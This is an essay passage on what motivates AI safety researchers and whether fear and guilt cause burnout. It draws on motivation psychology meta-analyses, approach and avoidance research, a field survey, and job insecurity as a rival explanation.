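Curiosity has a different weakness, which is that it can persist after the work has stopped mattering. A researcher who enjoys working out what one small part of a language model does can move on to the next part and enjoy it just as much. When someone asked people in AI safety what motivated them, one researcher half-jokingly answered 50% status, 45% intellectual curiosity and 5% concern about the consequences. The same researcher added that on the rare occasions when motivation ran very low, it helped to think about what was at stake, so the concern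 mattered most when the other motives had run out.

Fear can also speed up the race to build advanced AI. A commenter on the *swarm* post argued that a serious warning confirms the danger but can also make advanced AI seem more important, which increases the pressure on the United States to build it before China does. Another replied that anyone who had pictured the worst case would find such a race silly, like competing with an enemy to shoot yourself in the face first. The first commenter was describing fear of a rival, which speeds people up, and the second was describing fear of the AI itself, which might slow them down.

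Caution doesn't always require fear. Suppose an engineer finds a fault the day before her company plans to release a model. If she is only excited about the release, she has a reason to explain the fault away. Dread might stop her, but so might a firm rule or concern for the people the model could hurt. So the objection is a good one against Ngo's excitement and against curiosity alone, but it is weaker against Soares's proposal, because someone who cares about the people who could be hurt already has a reason to be careful.

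### If there is little time

A researcher who expects AI to become uncontrollable within months could accept that fear burns people out and still choose to use it, because she doesn't need to last ten years. Ajeya Cotra, who helped lead an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wrote afterwards that she expected extremely rapid advances over the next six months and wasn't sure there would be another warning before it was too late. *Alone again* quotes her, though its writer would bet on more warnings.

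An example with invented numbers shows when a sprint is worthwhile. Suppose one researcher works 60 hours a week for 26 weeks and then can't work at all for the next 26, while a colleague works a steady 40 hours a week throughout.

| End of week | Sprint, total hours | Steady, total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 1,560 | 1,040 |
| 39 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 52 | 1,560 | 2,080 |

The sprinter is ahead until week 39, so she was right to sprint if everything is decided before then. But over the full year, she does a quarter less work.

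Whether the sprint gives her more hours depends on how long she takes to recover and how sure she is of the deadline. If she came back after 13 weeks and then worked 40 hours a week, she would end the year with as many hours as her colleague, and a quicker recovery would put her ahead. If she needs the full 26 weeks off and the deadline could fall at week 26 or week 52, the sprint gives more hours on average only if week 26 is more likely.

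These sums treat every hour as equally useful, which Greenberg and Rodriguez would dispute because they think constant fear harms judgement. They don't estimate the loss, but if fear made each hour a third less useful, for example, 60 hours would achieve only as much as 40 hours without fear, and the sprinter would never be ahead. Bad judgement also does more harm when time is short, because someone who has half a year and spends two months on the wrong project loses a third of her time. Sprinting doesn't require fear either, since Soares's defiance could drive it just as well.

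Rodriguez's reasoning about the odds also applies to deadlines. She doesn't expect to make a difference if humanity was doomed from the start, or if AI was never a problem. She lets herself feel sad about the futures where nothing could have helped, and acts as if she is in one where her work can. By that reasoning, a researcher who could do nothing about a catastrophe six months away should plan for a later one, even if the early one is more likely, and work at a pace she can keep up. But someone drafting a safety bill for a vote next month has good reason to work the weekend.

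## Do fear and guilt cause burnout?

Nobody appears to have followed people in AI safety for several years, recording why they work and how exhausted they become. The closest evidence comes from questionnaires given to ordinary employees, from laboratory experiments, and from one small survey of people in the field.

### Guilt, care and interest in ordinary jobs

Most of the research on employees uses self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. It sorts motives by how far people act for their own reasons rather than under pressure. Guilt-driven motivation is a form of introjected motivation, which means acting to avoid guilt or shame or to protect one's self-esteem. Care is closest to identified motivation, which means acting because one values the goal. Curiosity is intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is interesting or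 enjoyable. Soares calls the motive he recommends "intrinsic", but psychologists would mostly call it identified, because someone can work on a spreadsheet to help save lives without enjoying the work.

Van den Broeck, Howard and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, pooled 124 samples of employees who had answered questions about why they worked and how they were doing. The table shows how strongly each motive correlated with burnout and with performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The teacher is an invented example.

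| Motive | Why a teacher marks essays on a Sunday | Burnout | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (amotivation) | She no longer knows | .44 | −.28 |
| External | The head teacher will complain if she doesn't | .08 | .04 |
| Introjected | She would feel guilty if she didn't | .08 | .28 |
| Identified | She thinks the comments help her pupils | −.25 | .43 |
| Intrinsic | She enjoys reading them | −.40 | .36 |

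Employees motivated by care or interest tended to have less burnout, consistent with the popular claim. But introjected motivation was almost unrelated to burnout, with a correlation of .08, which accounts for less than 1% of the differences in burnout between people. Employees with more introjected motivation also tended to perform better, though this link was weaker than the one for caring about the work.

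That weak result may be misleading, because most questionnaires on introjected motivation mix guilt with pride. They include both "it makes me feel proud of myself" and "otherwise I will feel ashamed of myself". In six samples, researchers measured only the motivation to avoid bad feelings, with items such as "Because I would feel guilty not doing it", and the correlation with burnout was .37. In forty samples that used mixed scales, it was .06.

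This is the best evidence that guilt in particular wears people out, but it is limited. The guilt-only scale was written for teachers and its questions are about specific tasks, so teaching may explain some of the difference. Two further samples, measured with a scale weighted heavily toward shame and disappointment, showed almost no relationship (.01).

A newer analysis, Hagger and Star's (2026) *Self‐Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes*, pooled 192 studies with 93,552 participants. Contrary to what Hagger and Star expected, employees with more introjected motivation reported slightly less burnout (−.15). When they held the other motives constant, the association became positive (.17), but the margin of error included zero. In the same model, introjected motivation went with lower well-being, worse performance and higher turnover.

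The sign could flip because people who feel guilty about their work usually care about it too. A nurse who would feel guilty about leaving a patient probably also thinks the patient matters. Van den Broeck and colleagues found a correlation of .54 between introjected and identified motivation. A simple correlation for guilt therefore includes some of the benefit of caring, and guilt looks worse once care is controlled for. However, statistical estimates of their separate effects can be unstable when motives overlap this much.

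These numbers also don't show whether people's motivation or their burnout changed first. In 157 of Hagger and Star's 192 studies, researchers questioned people only once. Someone who is already exhausted may stop enjoying her job and feel guilty about getting less done.

### Moving away from a threat

Self-determination theory has no separate category for dread of human extinction. The fears it covers are mostly about what other people might do, such as criticise or fire you, and they count as external motivation. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez told Greenberg that fear was a lot of her motivation, and gave disappointing others and being judged as examples. In Hagger and Star's model, external motivation had the strongest link with burnout of the four motives they compared (.33). So some of the fear that exhausts people in AI safety may have little to do with AI.

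An engineer who works because she is terrified for her nephews would be hard to classify. She might well agree on the questionnaire that she personally considers the work important, and that answer would count as caring.

Research on approach and avoidance motivation is more relevant to dread. *Avoidance motivation is resource depleting* (Elliot, Schüler and colleagues, 2013) defines avoidance motivation as what energises or directs people away from a threat or punishment, and approach motivation as what energises or directs them towards a reward. *Why Is Avoidance Motivation Problematic, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Roskes, Elliot and De Dreu, 2014) reviews work linking avoidance to poorer performance, depleted resources and lower well-being, particularly in the long run.

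Deadlines seem to worsen the effects of avoidance motivation. In four experiments using three types of task, Roskes, Elliot and colleagues found that time pressure hurt performance more when people were trying to avoid a bad outcome than when they were pursuing a good one (*Time Pressure Undermines Performance More Under Avoidance Than Approach Motivation*). This held even on tasks that suit the way people think when they are avoiding something. The researchers found no evidence that stress-related emotions explained the effect, so a person might perform worse without feeling especially bad.

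In the experiments, avoidance did the most harm when deadlines were short, which counts against the argument that fear is worth using when time is short. But the experiments don't settle the matter, because they measured performance rather than burnout, and laboratory tasks end quickly, while a researcher racing to finish a safety test may have months.

Avoidance motivation isn't always worse. In *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, Roskes, De Dreu and Nijstad (2012) argued that it can stimulate creativity through cognitive effort, although psychologists have often linked it to rigid thinking and so to less creativity. People can reach new ideas through persistence as well as flexible thinking. If frightened researchers have to work harder for the same ideas, their output could look fine for some time before the strain showed.

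*Should We Approach Approach and Avoid Avoidance?* (Scholer, Cornwell and Higgins, 2019) questions the common view that approach motivation is almost always better than avoidance, and proposes looking at motivation on different levels. These levels matter for safety work. An engineer may have an approach goal, such as a future in which her nephews grow old, and pursue it by looking every day for ways a model could fail, so telling her to think less about failure would make her worse at her job.

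One published reply to them, *A broad consideration of motivation, with a focus on approach motivation*, tried to set aside the question of whether approach or avoidance is better. Approach helps animals get resources, avoidance protects them from harm, and even worms need both. On that view, avoidance is a natural response to AI risk, and the problem is how to live with it for years.

The 2014 review proposed three ways of reducing the harm: removing stressors, giving people structure and focus, and creating opportunities to recover. None requires anyone to stop being afraid. A manager could tell a frightened researcher which two problems to work on this month and make sure she took her holiday. That is a more modest remedy than replacing her fear with excitement, as Ngo recommends, and probably easier.

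### What care costs

Even if care goes with less burnout on average, people who care deeply about their work may give up more for it. For *The Call of the Wild* (2009), J. Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson interviewed zookeepers in the United States and then surveyed keepers at 157 American and Canadian zoos. Keepers who felt called to the work identified with it more strongly and found it more meaningful. They were also more likely to see it as a moral duty and to sacrifice pay, personal time and comfort for it.

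The study was about sacrifice rather than burnout, so it doesn't show that callings exhaust people. But it makes it harder to separate care from obligation, because the keepers who most loved the work also felt most bound to do it. Employers can easily underpay keepers who can't imagine leaving.

The psychologist Robert Vallerand's distinction between harmonious and obsessive passion may fit AI safety better. People with harmonious passion choose an activity freely and can put it down. People with obsessive passion love the activity but feel compelled to do it, often because their self-esteem depends on it. Thomas Curran and colleagues pooled a decade of research in *The psychology of passion* (2015) and found that harmonious passion generally went with good outcomes, while obsessive passion went with both good and bad ones. Two researchers who care equally about preventing extinction could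 therefore fare quite differently if only one of them can stop thinking about it outside work.

It is also unclear whether care protects people by itself or mainly because those who care about their work tend to enjoy it. Identified motivation (care) and intrinsic motivation (interest) correlated at .77 in the 2021 analysis. Van den Broeck and colleagues estimated that all the motives together accounted for 27% of the differences in burnout between employees. Of that 27%, interest contributed about half, lack of motivation a third, care 9% and guilt 6%.

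By that estimate, the engineer who loves her nephews but finds her research tedious would get little protection from that love. In Hagger and Star's model, however, care was slightly more protective than interest (−.27 against −.16), though the margins of error overlap. The two analyses are more consistent on performance, which was more strongly linked to care than to interest, so someone motivated by care alone may do excellent work and still be tired.

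### What the survey of the field found

Greenberg's team surveyed people working on AI, other existential risks, animal welfare and building the EA community. The number of people who answered each question ranged from about 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

Respondents most often reported difficulty switching off from work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (the fear of not being good enough for one's position, 60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). The median respondent chose six problems from the list. Just over half (52%) said these problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. But very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression.

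These figures show that many people in these fields are struggling, but not how many. People chose whether to answer, and those with problems had more reason to. Some who had burned out completely may have left and never seen the survey. Even with a random sample of this size, the burnout figure would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show that AI safety is harder on people than law or nursing.

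The survey is even weaker evidence about motives. Greenberg says its basic questions covered whether people had psychological difficulties, what kind, how serious they were, and what had helped. He doesn't mention asking why people did the work. Respondents reported guilt as a problem, but someone who feels guilty about resting may work for reasons other than avoiding guilt.

The percentages don't even show whether the people who felt guilty were the ones who were burned out. If the same hundred people answered both questions, 56 reported guilt and 59 reported burnout. Those figures would fit if all 56 guilty people were burned out, along with three of the other 44, which would strongly support the popular claim. They would also fit if only 15 of the guilty people were burned out, along with all 44 of the others, which would suggest that guilt protects people from burnout. Greenberg's team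 could narrow this down by publishing how answers to the two questions overlapped.

A few of the written answers describe anxiety followed by burnout. One respondent "swung between being frantic and anxious" while working as hard as possible, and being deeply burnt out and procrastinating. This is the cycle of panic and collapse that Greenberg warns about. The account deserves some weight, but it doesn't show whether the anxiety or the long hours caused the burnout.

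### Hopelessness and working conditions

Burnout might instead come from hopelessness. In the 2021 analysis, amotivation, or having no motive at all, was more strongly associated with burnout than any of the motives were. People can be amotivated because they see no connection between what they do and the outcome they want, or because they feel unable to do the work. A researcher who thinks humanity is doomed whatever she does could be amotivated even though she cares enormously. A kinder motive wouldn't help her, because she would still believe her work made no difference.

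The correlation of .44 between amotivation and burnout probably overstates how closely the two are related, because their measures partly overlap. Questionnaires measure amotivation with statements such as "it's pointless work", and cynicism about one's job is part of the definition of burnout.

Greenberg compares depression to being trapped in a cave with enough water and mushrooms to survive but nothing worth doing. He thinks people become depressed when they feel they can no longer produce anything of value. In behavioural activation, one effective treatment, patients list activities they usually enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy each one, do it, and then rate how much they enjoyed it. They usually enjoy the activities more than they predicted.

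Some survey respondents similarly reported that their anxiety about AI risk fell once they started working on the problem. A couple complained that the survey gave them no way to say that the work had improved their mental health. These reports are hard to reconcile with a simple account in which frightened people join the field and burn out. The relief may also make it harder to stop working, if the dread returns when they take a week off.

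Hopelessness can't be the whole explanation either. Only 29% of respondents reported depression or hopelessness, which the survey combined into one item. If the same people answered both questions, at least half of those who reported burnout didn't report feeling hopeless.

The other rival explanation is job insecurity. Many people enter AI safety through fellowships that last a few months, then apply for an extension, a grant or another fellowship. This gives them a good reason to work weekends even if they never think about extinction. Early-career academics competing for permanent posts face similar insecurity, so they would make a useful comparison group. If they burned out as often as AI safety researchers with equally insecure jobs, thinking about extinction would look like a less important cause of burnout.

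Hagger and Star's results give some support to this explanation. They looked at how far employees felt that their managers and other leaders supported their autonomy, competence and relationships with others. In their simplified model, employees with more support had less burnout and turnover (−.19 for the two combined). Only about a sixth of that link ran through the psychological needs and motives in the model, so supportive management was linked to less burnout and turnover largely for other reasons. Most of the underlying studies measured everything at one point in time, however, so the link may partly reflect burned-out employees judging their managers more harshly.

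Working conditions can also cause the fear and guilt that people blame for burnout. A researcher whose funding ends in March may start to feel guilty about every free evening, and she may attribute the guilt to her conscience or to AI. If a two-year contract would end the guilt, then the insecure job was causing it, and essays about replacing guilt would not address the cause. A funder could test this by randomly choosing which equally qualified grantees get two years of funding instead of six months, and asking all of them about guilt, fear and exhaustion throughout the study.
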